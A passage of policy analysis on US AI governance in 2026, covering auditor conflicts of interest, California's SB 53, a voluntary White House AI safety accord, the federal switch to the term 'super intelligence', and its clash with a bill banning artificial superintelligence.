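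AI auditors could face the same conflict if developers chose and paid them. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, would be more informative if auditors had to publish both what they checked and what they could not test. Otherwise a developer might advertise an audit of its paperwork as proof that its model was safe.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The rule applies whether or not an auditor is involved, but it would not usually stop a company from accurately naming its auditor and leaving customers to draw the wrong conclusion.

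### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside evaluations and board oversight. The controls would cover both training and deployment, and would include attempts to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

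The accord gives officials no new power to refuse a training run or punish a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Yet the signatories can truthfully say that they agreed safety commitments with the president at the White House. Investors and foreign governments may see that as a clearer sign of political support than a licence from an agency that sometimes rejects applications.

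In an executive order that day, Trump also told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents, where the law allowed. The White House wanted a name that expressed the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Roll Call reports that Trump had earlier objected to "artificial", saying the word "makes it sound fake".

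The new name makes it harder to explain what the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. The bill uses "artificial superintelligence" for systems that nobody should build, while federal agencies now use almost the same word for ordinary AI that the administration wants to encourage. Someone who hears an official praise American "super intelligence" might reasonably think the government approves of the systems the bill would outlaw.

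In the week before the accord, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. Chinese officials have more reason to pay attention to those remarks than to the one-page accord's safety promises. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, which means around the beginning of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets.
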